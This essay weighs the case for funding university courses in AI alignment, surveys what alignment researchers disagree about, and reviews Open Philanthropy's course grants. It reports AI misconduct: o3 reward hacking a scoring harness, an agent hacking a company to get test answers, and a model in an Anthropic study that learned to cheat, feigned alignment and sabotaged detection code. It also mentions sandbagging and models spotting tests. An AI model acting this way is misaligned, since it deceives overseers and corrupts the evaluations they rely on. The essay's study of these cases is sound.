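# Funding university courses in AI alignment, and the difficulty of deciding what to teach

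## The proposal and the argument against it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. The term also refers to research on that problem. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's tendency to apply its abilities in ways that fit "human intentions, values, or norms". The intentions that count may be those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole.

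AI safety is the study of preventing harm from AI, and alignment is one part of it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) puts organisational procedures and government standards under safety, and keeps "alignment" for the technical problem of keeping highly capable systems compatible with human values even under the worst conditions. Many university courses that teach alignment use the name "AI safety".

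METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a clear example of a misaligned system. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, which is a small program for a graphics chip. The scoring software computed the correct answer, then checked and timed o3's program. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring software for the stored answer and returned that instead of computing it. It also disabled a step that the timing relied on, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. When the testers asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

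So o3 could tell what the user wanted but did something else. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because training rewards a model for high scores and cheating is one way to get them. On another task, METR told the model not to cheat, and the instruction made almost no difference.

Newer models have done the same. In summer 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute wrote that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, according to NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent hacked into another company that July to get the answers to a test it was taking. In December, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less. That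 is good news, but METR had pointed out the year before that if developers penalise only the cheating they can detect, a model may learn to cheat in ways they can't detect.

One way to get more people working on AI alignment is to pay universities to teach it. A foundation, a government or a private donor might pay to free a professor from other teaching so that she can write a new course, or endow a post. Funders call this field-building, which means spending money or effort to increase the number and skill of people working on a subject. The difficulty is that alignment researchers disagree about much of what such a course should contain.

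### What a university would have to build

A course is a unit of teaching, usually a term long, for which a student earns credit. Its syllabus sets out the topics, the readings and the assessment. A curriculum is what students of a subject are expected to learn, across one course or several. One professor can write a syllabus in a summer, but a curriculum becomes established only when other teachers adopt it.

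A new course normally begins with a teacher who is willing to give it. The department has to approve it and find room in that person's teaching load, which often means someone stops teaching another course. The teacher chooses the readings and assessments, and enough students have to sign up.

Proposing a new course takes fairly little paperwork. At MIT, a department submits an electronic form with its head's approval and a statement of why the subject is needed. The guidelines discourage a lengthy rationale, though the committee may ask for a syllabus. At UC Riverside, a proposal goes from the teacher to the department, then to the registrar and a faculty committee, with an extra review for graduate courses. San Diego State University also offers temporary "topics" courses, which may run for at most four semesters with the same title and content unless the department has applied to make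 them permanent. This option suits a subject whose content is still changing. None of these procedures requires the teacher to show that specialists elsewhere agree with the syllabus.

"Teaching alignment at university" can mean four quite different undertakings:

- **A week in another course.** A lecturer in machine learning adds a session on reward hacking, usually without asking anyone.
- **An elective.** This is a whole course that students may choose to take, such as Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), with thirteen lectures in the autumn of 2026.
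- **A degree track.** Students follow a planned sequence of courses, either inside an existing degree or as a degree of its own. Stanford offers artificial intelligence as one of ten tracks in its computer science major, while the University of Southern California has opened a separate AI degree, as the Los Angeles Times' *USC and UCLA bet big on AI* (2026) reports.
- **A department.** It hires its own professors and grants its own degrees.

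A new degree takes much more work to approve. For a graduate degree, MIT (2026) requires a letter of intent by the end of June and a full proposal by October. The sponsors then take the plan through a graduate committee, the provost's cabinet and a policy committee, which discusses it in February or March. Only after that does the faculty consider it. New undergraduate degrees at MIT also go to the faculty and its standing committees.

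Even a department does not make a discipline. Krishnan's *What Are Academic Disciplines?* (2009) lists six marks of one: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge about it, theories that organise the knowledge, a technical vocabulary, research methods suited to the object, and an institutional form, meaning taught subjects, departments and professional associations. Krishnan thinks the institutional form may matter most, because a discipline uses it to train its future teachers. Hammarfelt, writing for the International Society for Knowledge Organization, puts even more weight on institutions, especially control over degrees, journals and jobs. One definition he discusses requires degree-granting departments at many universities. Alignment has an object of research, a vocabulary and some methods, but very little specialist knowledge, organising theory or institutional form.

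Even AI courses in general are still upper-level electives at many institutions, according to *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), and the experts consulted for that study disagreed over whether a separate AI major was desirable. For alignment, then, the near-term choice is mostly between a week in an existing course and a separate elective.

### Five premises

The dispute over funding comes down to five claims.

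1. Alignment needs more trained people.
2. Universities can train them in large numbers.
3. Money can get universities to teach the subject.
4. A course can be built only where experts agree on what is correct.
5. Alignment researchers do not agree on what is correct.

Premises 1 to 3 give a funder a reason to pay, because there is a shortage, universities could relieve it, and a grant would get them started. But if premises 4 and 5 are both true, nobody can build a real alignment course yet, however large the grant, and the money would at most add a new course title to the catalogue. A supporter of the proposal therefore has to reject or at least weaken one of those two premises.

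The claim that there is a shortage has reasonable support. *Expert Survey* (2025), a report on research priorities in AI reliability and security, suggests that a lack of specialists may be one cause of underinvestment in the work, and recommends scholarships and research grants for students. But some people in the field doubt that more researchers are what it needs. In a 2022 forum debate, a commenter named Simon wrote that alignment needs a few researchers of the calibre of Paul Christiano, a leading figure in the field, far more than it needs many who are merely very good. If he is right, a large lecture course is an inefficient way to meet that need, though a few exceptional students might still first hear of the problem there. The forum post *AI safety university groups* calls universities a major source of potential talent and says that the vast majority of students, even among those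 interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety.

Universities' ability to do the training depends partly on equipment. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and attributes its lead over universities largely to computing power. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. This gap limits universities' frontier research more than their teaching, because students can use published cases and small models to learn how reward hacking arises.

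The claim that money can influence universities is the easiest to check, because funders have already tried it. Researchers clearly disagree, though it is less clear how deeply. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds subfields that share the word "alignment" but differ in motivation and scope, and *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) warns that the field may fragment further.

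The remaining claim, that a course requires agreement, looks too strong if read strictly. Krishnan notes that English literature passes as a discipline although it has no unifying theory or method and no stable object of research, and Hammarfelt says that many humanities and social sciences lack agreed conventions. A teacher can also make a dispute the subject of a course and examine students on how well they state each side and handle the evidence.

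A weaker version of the argument is harder to dismiss. A course can be taught without agreement, but its content then depends more on the teacher's own tastes and connections. The encyclopedia entry *Academic Disciplines* reports a similar pattern in publishing: in disciplines with low consensus, members of editorial boards are more likely to accept papers from their own universities. The problem also grows with the size of the program. A teacher with a single week on alignment can present an open question and leave it open. In a degree, later courses build on earlier ones, so someone has to decide what the earlier ones establish, and a department has to decide whom to hire.

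### The case for universities, and the main reply

Much of the argument over whether alignment belongs in universities has taken place on internet forums, among people who already cared about the subject. One post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, gave academics more credit than many readers thought they deserved. It listed nine relevant things that academia had done in two decades, then two from a single recent year that seemed more important, both from the small safety community around effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good). A sceptical commenter could not reconcile this evidence with the post's claim about the relative productivity of the two groups.

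In 2022 *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued for bringing more alignment research into academia. The field had developed in independent centres such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among self-directed researchers and in start-ups, partly because the early community thought academia was not ready for it. The essay said that people outside science rely on academia to tell "knowledge from quackery", that writing papers forces researchers to state a concrete problem and offer a concrete solution, and that universities can give beginners a mentor. It conceded that academia is bureaucratic, slow and prone to publication races. It also addressed the objection that alignment has no paradigm yet, using Thomas Kuhn's term for the shared problems, methods and model solutions that guide a scientific field. It replied that alignment needed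 at least one paradigm but could have several.

A commenter named Steven replied that the essay conflated four claims. He agreed that academics should do good alignment work but rejected the idea that funders should therefore stop supporting independent researchers, which the author then denied having meant. He supported the goal of making good alignment research more common in universities. However, he wanted to judge each plan separately, because a university might accept money for a chair and relabel its professors' existing work. He also liked the idea of a field with well-defined and widely accepted problems, but said "you can't just wish that into existence". Steven credited company researchers with much of the recent progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. The author answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods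 for explaining a model's outputs.

Simon wrote that academics have to publish, so they work on what current systems allow and choose subproblems they can finish quickly instead of trying to understand the core difficulty. Others have since repeated this objection more than any other. Simon also thought academia was too slow, since it might solve alignment in a hundred years when the world needs it solved in ten.

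In a later post, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a doctoral student in Amsterdam expected universities to take a growing share of the work regardless. The student knew of one faculty member there who wanted to design a course that would include scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. One commenter wrote that to get into a serious AI venue, you generally have to show that something works or explain something people have already observed. He could not imagine a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humanity. Another expected most academic output to be "safety but not alignment", but added that academia is so big that even 0.05 per cent of its work could turn out to be critical.

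The first of those readers admitted to having little data, but there is some from a neighbouring field. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) reports interviews with researchers who apply AI to social problems about their work. One contrasted students who publish three papers a year with a student who spends months on engineering to get a system into use, with no clear route to a paper. Navaie similarly complains that the pressure to publish novel work quickly rewards improvements in average performance, while alignment research has to address rare and extreme failures.

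In 2022 the essay's author replied to Simon that some distortion of this sort would still be better than a field unable to measure its progress. Later events have strengthened that reply. Simon assumed that advanced AI would probably be quite different from the machine learning of the time, so work on aligning existing systems would not be much use. Four years later, existing systems cheat on tests and break out of the environments meant to contain them, and a modest, publishable study of one such system can be directly relevant to alignment. Such a study is less likely to help with the cases that worry METR most, where people cannot judge whether a model has behaved well.

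The objection is also about research, and professors can teach a subject even if it is hard to publish on. The pressure to publish still affects teaching, because professors tend to teach what they study and preparing a new course takes time away from writing papers. A grant can pay for that time, but it will do less to influence the choice of topics, since a professor funded to teach alignment may still lean towards the parts that journals accept.

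## What alignment researchers disagree about

The case against funding alignment courses depends partly on the claim that alignment researchers do not agree on what is correct. They do argue a great deal, mostly in public, about what the alignment problem is, how hard it is, whether we can learn anything about later models from experiments on today's, and which methods are worth the effort. A teacher can accommodate some of these disputes more easily than others.

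### What the problem is

In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings of "AI alignment" by what people want to align and what they want to align it to.

In one meaning of "alignment", called task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want, so a language model that invents facts or ignores instructions is misaligned. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used the word this way. A second meaning, social judiciousness, concerns a system's effects on the society that uses it. A recommendation system may maximise clicks as its designers asked and still count as misaligned because it polarises its users. The third meaning, takeover avoidance, concerns future systems that are more capable than people, pursue goals of their own and hide those goals until nobody can interfere. The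 phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on this problem.

These differences are more than vocabulary if, as Jha and colleagues argue, work on one problem doesn't always help with the others. Their example is research that makes models hallucinate less. People worried about misinformation should welcome it, but someone worried about takeover may object, because a more competent model that better understands its own situation could also scheme more effectively against its overseers, or deliberately do badly on a test. Probably few researchers would oppose making models more accurate, but the example shows how two people could both work on "alignment" and want different things from the same experiment.

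Definitions account for little of the disagreement among people who argue about extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used 7,477 paired comparisons to classify the points on which opinions about existential risk from AI diverged. Only 3 per cent concerned definitions, while 37 per cent concerned cause and effect, 25 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent facts and 16 per cent values. These people have mostly settled on AI takeover as their subject, and confusion over the word "alignment" arises when they meet colleagues from other parts of AI. Even so, some researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) rejected the assumptions behind the takeover scenario, and some worried more about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence.

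### How hard it is

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph that researchers often use to compare their views on how hard alignment is. At the easy end, aligning AI is like building a steam engine, then, as the difficulty rises, like the Apollo programme and like solving the P versus NP problem in computer science. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on the question and quotes Anthropic's view that alignment could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible".

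Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, placed himself on Olah's graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay of November 2025. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but that the problem could still turn out to be as hard as Apollo because the field has not yet met the difficult part. He worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards a model for gathering money and influence, and a model that develops long-term goals has a reason to fake good behaviour so that its developers leave those goals alone. Two years earlier, he had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this kind of training at 20 to 25 per cent.

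Some researchers have become much less worried about alignment. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research funder ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, takes a middle position in *Alignment is not solved*, writing that the problem increasingly looks solvable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) rejects that view and calls for more scrutiny of the opportunities lost to alignment research.

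Researchers disagree even about whether the models they use every day are aligned. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, especially on large tasks that are hard to check. An AI company employee replied that Greenblatt probably had people like him in mind, since he sometimes says that current AIs are pretty aligned, but he did not dispute Greenblatt's particular claims. The two seem to have seen much the same behaviour and to disagree about how bad it is.

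More evidence may not settle these disagreements soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts in repeated rounds, found more disagreement about the severity of risks such as misalignment, which have no past cases from which to estimate a rate.

The headline probabilities also mix technical judgements with political ones, so two people can agree about the engineering and still give very different odds of disaster. Greenblatt has written that the world could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent if governments coordinated and invested heavily in safety. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible but does not expect companies to build it without regulation. Nate Soares, one of the field's best-known pessimists, says people misread him as thinking that alignment is extraordinarily difficult on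 a purely technical level, which he calls "flatly false" in *A central AI alignment problem*. He is pessimistic in large part because almost nobody seems to him to be working on the central obstacles.

### Whether today's models tell us about later ones

*Disagreements about Alignment*, a forum essay, puts researchers on a spectrum. At one end are those who believe that methods which align today's systems will also align systems as capable as people. They see alignment as an ordinary science in which experiments will eventually decide between rival theories. At the other end are those who believe that success on a weaker system gives no information about a stronger one. The essay calls this disagreement perhaps the biggest barrier to a common understanding in the field, because an optimist may announce a solution based on evidence that a pessimist considers irrelevant.

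Soares is near the pessimistic end, and he argues from evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants by giving them drives, such as hunger and lust, that usually led to that result. Then human culture took off, people became far more capable in a short time, and they invented birth control. Soares expects something similar to happen with AI and calls it the sharp left turn. Developers will train a system until it behaves well in every situation they can check. At some point its abilities will improve suddenly across many fields, partly through what it works out for itself rather than through training. He thinks its good behaviour will not carry over, because nothing in that process preserves it.

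Researchers who work empirically have several replies. Garriga-Alonso argues that progress has been extremely smooth and that no single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. Leike says his team can improve its safeguards step by step as the models improve. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputed the idea that the hard parts of alignment have produced little evidence so far. The commenter wrote that developers have now built very capable systems and have observed that intelligence does not always look like ruthless optimisation.

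Hubinger accepts much of this, but only for models whose work people can still check. As long as a person can read a record of what the model did and see whether something went wrong, the developers can correct it and try again. They lose that feedback once the work is too complicated to follow. He wrote in 2025 that models had not reached this point. They have become much more capable since then, so his distinction may soon matter in practice.

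### An example: cheating that spreads

A November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic shows where alignment researchers stop agreeing. The team tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also becomes worse in other ways. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat, such as ending a program early with a signal that makes every test appear to have passed. Then they trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training process, which they knew allowed this kind of cheating.

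The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it kept misbehaving in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

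They also found a simple remedy, called inoculation prompting. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but much less of the other misbehaviour followed. This is probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad character.

One can criticise the set-up, since the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it. But the result is not in dispute. Hubinger treats it as established, and Garriga-Alonso and Soares could accept it without changing their other views.

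They disagree about what it implies. An optimist would see the field working as it should, because researchers found an alarming failure in the laboratory and a way to reduce it that takes little effort. Hubinger considers it the easy version of the problem, because the bad intentions of the misaligned models he has seen so far were visible in their written reasoning. He expects later models to hide theirs better, and not only because they will be cleverer. He argues that a weak model playing a misaligned AI tends to imitate science fiction villains, who are easy to recognise. A stronger model can work out how a real superintelligent system would behave, and training will favour that character because it does better at the tasks. Soares's view implies a still harder test for this kind of remedy, which would have to survive the sharp left turn.

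A teacher could set the whole study as an exercise. Students can explain why the team compared different training instructions, or try a small version themselves, and the teacher can mark their answers about what happened as right or wrong. But no one knows yet whether inoculation prompting will work on a system that people can't supervise.

### Which methods deserve effort

In July 2022, Soares examined whether each of several research plans dealt with the sharp left turn. He wrote the piece as conversations with imagined versions of his colleagues and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. He concluded that the field was basically not working on the hard problem.

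One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knew how to keep a system truthful after its abilities jumped, just as nobody knew how to make it keep producing diamonds. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knew. He objected that the first might develop concepts the second could not read, and that if the second kept up, its designers would have to keep it honest too. Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into many narrow services seemed to him to avoid the problem, because services weak enough to be safe would also be too weak to help much. He thought better of John Wentworth's search for a mathematical account of why different minds settle on the same concepts. He doubted that it would succeed, but thought it would address the right problem if it did.

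Soares imagined Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, two empirically minded researchers, replying that he was overconfident about the sharp left turn and that a modest amount of cleverness in training might be enough. He granted that clever ideas might suffice and asked for specific ones. The imagined pair could only suggest training the system with the danger in mind and hoping for the best, which he thought did not begin to address the problem. However, ignoring the sharp left turn makes a plan bad only if the turn is coming, which his post did not set out to prove.

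The disagreement is less complete than it sounds, because Soares supports much of the work he criticises. He wanted more interpretability research and only doubted that it would be enough. Three years later, Hubinger started his list of priorities with interpretability, reasoning that a capable model can learn to act well during a test, but that it is less clear it can learn not to think about doing so. He also recommends work on scalable oversight, on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, and on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do if it were misaligned. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

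Evidence can also settle an argument over methods. Interpretability researchers worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's internal activity into separate, recognisable concepts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes negative results with this method on practical tasks and its decision to give the method lower priority. Soares's disagreement with Hubinger is harder to resolve this way, because the system that would provide the evidence does not exist yet.

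### What surveys of researchers show

Forum essays overrepresent people who like to argue, so surveys are a useful check on them. But none of the surveys so far used a random sample of alignment researchers, and several are quite small.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of those who gave an occupation were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these produced some of the largest gaps. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

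| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably covers only seven people. Most of them reached Field through a single fellowship in Cambridge. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about disagreement among alignment researchers, and much more about how far their views are from those of other AI researchers.

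Field found two clusters of belief among respondents, with some regarding AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that might escape control. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about alignment research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism about AI risk, but it is equally possible that people who are already worried read more about the subject. Respondents' opinions hardly changed after they read a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or another technology.

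These results matter for a new course because ordinary AI academics would sit on the committee that approves it. Thirty per cent of the academics had either never heard of the alignment problem or only heard of it. But across the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought safety work often wastes time. A professor who proposed an alignment course to such colleagues would probably find more of them unfamiliar with the subject than opposed to it.

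*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* is more informative about disagreement among people closer to the field. It reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their estimates of the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The median was 25 per cent, and half of the answers fell between 14 and 50. Some of this spread arose because respondents understood "lose power" in different ways. In papers written for the summit, attendees also disagreed over how well alignment was going, and over whether letting AI do the alignment research is a real strategy or just a hope. They agreed that the field was short of talent more than money, which supports the first premise of the case for courses. One respondent, though, thought it much more important to recruit experienced people who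 could found organisations than to train juniors.

The full range of views may be even wider. One critic in the comments estimated that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and another named groups whose strongest critics may not have been there, including academic machine learning and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Researchers agree more about research methods than the essays suggest. In 2024 AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers, recruited through posts on two forums. They considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising directions and were least excited by theoretical work. They also predicted quite accurately how their colleagues would rank the options. But they generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment,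 or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well.

*Expert Survey* supports the same conclusion. Its 53 respondents rated areas of technical research for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. All but one respondent named at least one direction as both important and tractable. However, the survey was biased towards enthusiasm, because the organisers invited researchers who had written key papers in each area and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. Several of the top areas received only three or four ratings. The two-year horizon also counted against slow theoretical work. Respondents rated methods for eliciting a model's hidden knowledge, one of the plans that Soares discussed, as important but not tractable on that budget.

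CaML's 2026 poll, *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, asked whether deceptive AIs will evade interpretability tools. Among voters on the Effective Altruism Forum, 84 per cent agreed, but a panel of 14 researchers split almost evenly. One panellist wrote that the tools should still work with reasonable precautions. CaML works on compassion in AI systems, and a reader pointed out that nearly half of its panel specialised in animal welfare, digital minds or extreme suffering.

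### Whether the field has a paradigm

A more theoretical version of the worry about courses comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn wrote that a group usually forms specialist journals and learned societies, and claims a special place in the curriculum, around the time it first accepts a single paradigm. Before that, every author has to start again from the foundations, as writers on light did before Newton. Afterwards, a textbook can take the foundations for granted, and students learn by working through standard problems with accepted solutions.

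If alignment has no paradigm, Kuhn's account suggests that it is too early to give it a place in the curriculum. But Kuhn was describing what usually happened rather than stating a rule, and he excluded fields such as medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a need in society. People who cite him on alignment tend to leave out this exception, though alignment looks much more like these fields than like optics. Universities teach medicine because people are ill, and they taught it long before doctors had a correct theory of disease.

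Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. *Disagreements about Alignment* treats it as uncontroversial that people do not yet understand how the different approaches to alignment fit together. The essay calls for agreement on whether a given line of research would help to align an advanced system if it succeeded, but not for everyone to work on the same thing.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher whose work the essay draws on, compared alignment with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are to compute. A reader trained in complexity theory can tell where a new paper fits in the field without knowing who wrote it. In alignment, he found that the best clue was often the author's name, because each leading researcher had a separate school. But Shimi did not want a single paradigm, because he feared that choosing one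 would fix the definition of the problem before anybody understood it well enough. He preferred to sort research by whether it defines the terms, explores what the definitions imply, or tries to solve the problem as defined. One reader replied that this sorting was also an attempt to give the field a paradigm.

In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Steven Byrnes told the 2022 advocate of academic alignment research that a paradigm cannot be wished into existence. He wrote that nobody wants the field to be pre-paradigmatic, and that it is so only to the extent that people are still looking for the right paradigms. He thought it already had well-defined problems to some extent. Another participant doubted that outsiders could help by working on simplified problems, because anyone who can simplify the problem usefully may already have done the hardest part.

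Not everyone accepts the label "pre-paradigmatic". An alignment researcher who does not belong to effective altruism wrote that he read widely in the subject and met the term almost only on that movement's forums, on those of the closely related rationalist community, and in courses their members had designed. He suspected that the label reflected these communities more than it described alignment. Some funders had said that they wanted to support pre-paradigmatic work, which gave researchers a reason never to leave that stage. This is one reader's impression, and an incentive to use a label does not make the label wrong. But he also observed that much alignment work adopts an existing framework and works within it, and later events support him. The DeepMind team that tested sparse autoencoders and moved on was doing what Kuhn called normal science. Parts of alignment now have accepted problems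 and ways to judge a solution, but researchers still disagree about whether describing an ideal agent mathematically is the right problem to work on.

### What researchers have agreed in writing

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities records some areas where researchers agree. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, including American and Chinese researchers, drew up this common list of problems at a conference in April 2025. They grouped the problems into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after their release. They concentrated on topics that rivals would have an interest in studying together.

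Researchers can agree on a list of this kind more easily than on an order of priority. *Expert Survey* includes the Singapore document among several overviews that describe research directions without ranking them. Soares and Leike could both endorse the document and still disagree about which directions matter. An unranked list of topics still gives a teacher a good part of what a syllabus needs.

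The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers the evidence and separates what researchers have observed from what they expect. It records, for example, that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable. It also reports that experts differ widely on whether people might lose control of AI altogether. Its definition of alignment leaves open whose intentions count, so it avoids the differences that Jha and colleagues describe without resolving them. A lecturer could take most of the factual content of an introductory course from this report and truthfully tell students that a large international group of experts backed it.

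### Which disagreements would stop a teacher

Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is, but their disagreement would hardly affect a syllabus. A student can learn how reward hacking arises, or repeat a small part of MacDiarmid's experiment, whether she thinks the chance of disaster is 5 or 95 per cent.

The different meanings of "alignment" cause more trouble, though mainly between courses. Within a course, the professor can say in the first lecture that the subject is takeover and not polarisation. But students who pass "AI alignment" at different universities may have read almost nothing in common. Employers and graduate schools could not rely on the name, and a department that wanted to follow its introductory course with an advanced one would have to decide which problem both were about.

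Disagreement about methods is harder to accommodate when it affects what students must know beforehand. Interpretability requires programming and some experience with neural networks, while agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised goal-directed systems, draws on logic, probability and decision theory. A lecturer can spend a week on each, but a degree has to require certain mathematics courses of everyone, and its designers cannot wait for Soares and his critics to settle their argument before choosing them.

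Because researchers disagree about whether today's experiments apply to later systems, it would be unfair for examiners to mark students on which side they take. Examiners can fairly ask what an experiment found, or ask for the best case for and against applying its findings to a more capable model.

The most serious obstacle would be if teachers could not tell good work from bad. They mostly can for experimental work, because they can apply machine learning's standards and ask whether the comparison was fair and whether others can reproduce the result. Theoretical work is harder to judge. A teacher can check a student's proof about idealised agents line by line, but *Disagreements about Alignment* points out that a theorem that holds in an idealised setting may not apply to the real world. Two competent examiners could therefore agree that the proof was correct but give the essay built on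 it very different marks.

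## The Open Philanthropy course development grants

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a programme of grants for academics to develop new university courses. Alignment came first on its list of topics, although alignment researchers still disagreed about what was correct. The programme is the most direct test so far of the third premise in the case for funding, that money can get universities to teach alignment. The grants led to new courses, but only a few were about alignment, and there is little sign that any of those has become a regular part of a university's teaching.

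### The terms

Coefficient Giving wanted alignment courses that would discuss the risks from AI systems much more capable than their designers, especially risks to human survival. It also wanted these courses to cover the technical research and examine how it bears on the problem. Applicants could instead propose courses on the long-run effects of AI, biological catastrophes, global catastrophes in general, effective altruism or longtermism, roughly the view that we should give significant weight to the long-term consequences of our actions. The funder said it would welcome critical approaches to any of these subjects.

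Academics in any country could apply with a one-page outline, a short reading list, a budget and a CV. A grant could pay for summer work, a teaching buyout (which frees a professor from an existing course), graduate student help, and guest speakers (up to $10,000). A mid-career academic who wanted a summer salary or a buyout could expect roughly $30,000 to $50,000 in total. Universities usually add a charge to grants for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. Open Philanthropy capped this charge at 10 per cent of the direct costs.

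Open Philanthropy set fairly loose conditions after the award. It hoped that grantees would teach the course at least three times, but did not require it. Grantees had to submit the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations, half a page on how the teaching had gone and, if the university allowed it, the final exam. Open Philanthropy encouraged them to publish the syllabus and accepted that the finished course might differ somewhat from the outline, as long as the topic stayed the same.

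The programme was open by August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley won $53,983 for a course on forecasting, according to *UC Berkeley — Course Development Support (Jacob Steinhardt)* by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. The latest dated award on the list of grantees is from March 2025. A year later the funder listed the programme as closed "for the foreseeable future", without giving a reason.

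### What the money bought

Coefficient Giving lists 17 past awards. Only two of the courses have "alignment" in the title: Daniel Brown's "Human-AI Alignment" at the University of Utah, and Federico Faroldi's "Law, Ethics, and AI: Alignment and Normative Risk" at the University of Pavia. Two more covered alignment along with other topics, and another was about interpretability. The table groups all 17 by main subject and totals the amounts from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures award notices.

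| Main subject | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI, including alignment | 5 | $159,000 |
| Effective altruism | 5 | $150,000, with one amount missing |
| Longtermism | 4 | $119,000 |
| Other (forecasting, practical ethics, science journalism and global problems) | 3 | $189,000 |

The sorting involves some judgement. For instance, one course covered both effective altruism and longtermism and is listed under effective altruism. The list also omits at least one small award, $6,160 for a critical introduction to effective altruism, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *University of Warsaw effective altruism course development*. Neither point affects the main finding that about a quarter of the money went to courses on AI and more than half of the awards went to courses on effective altruism and longtermism.

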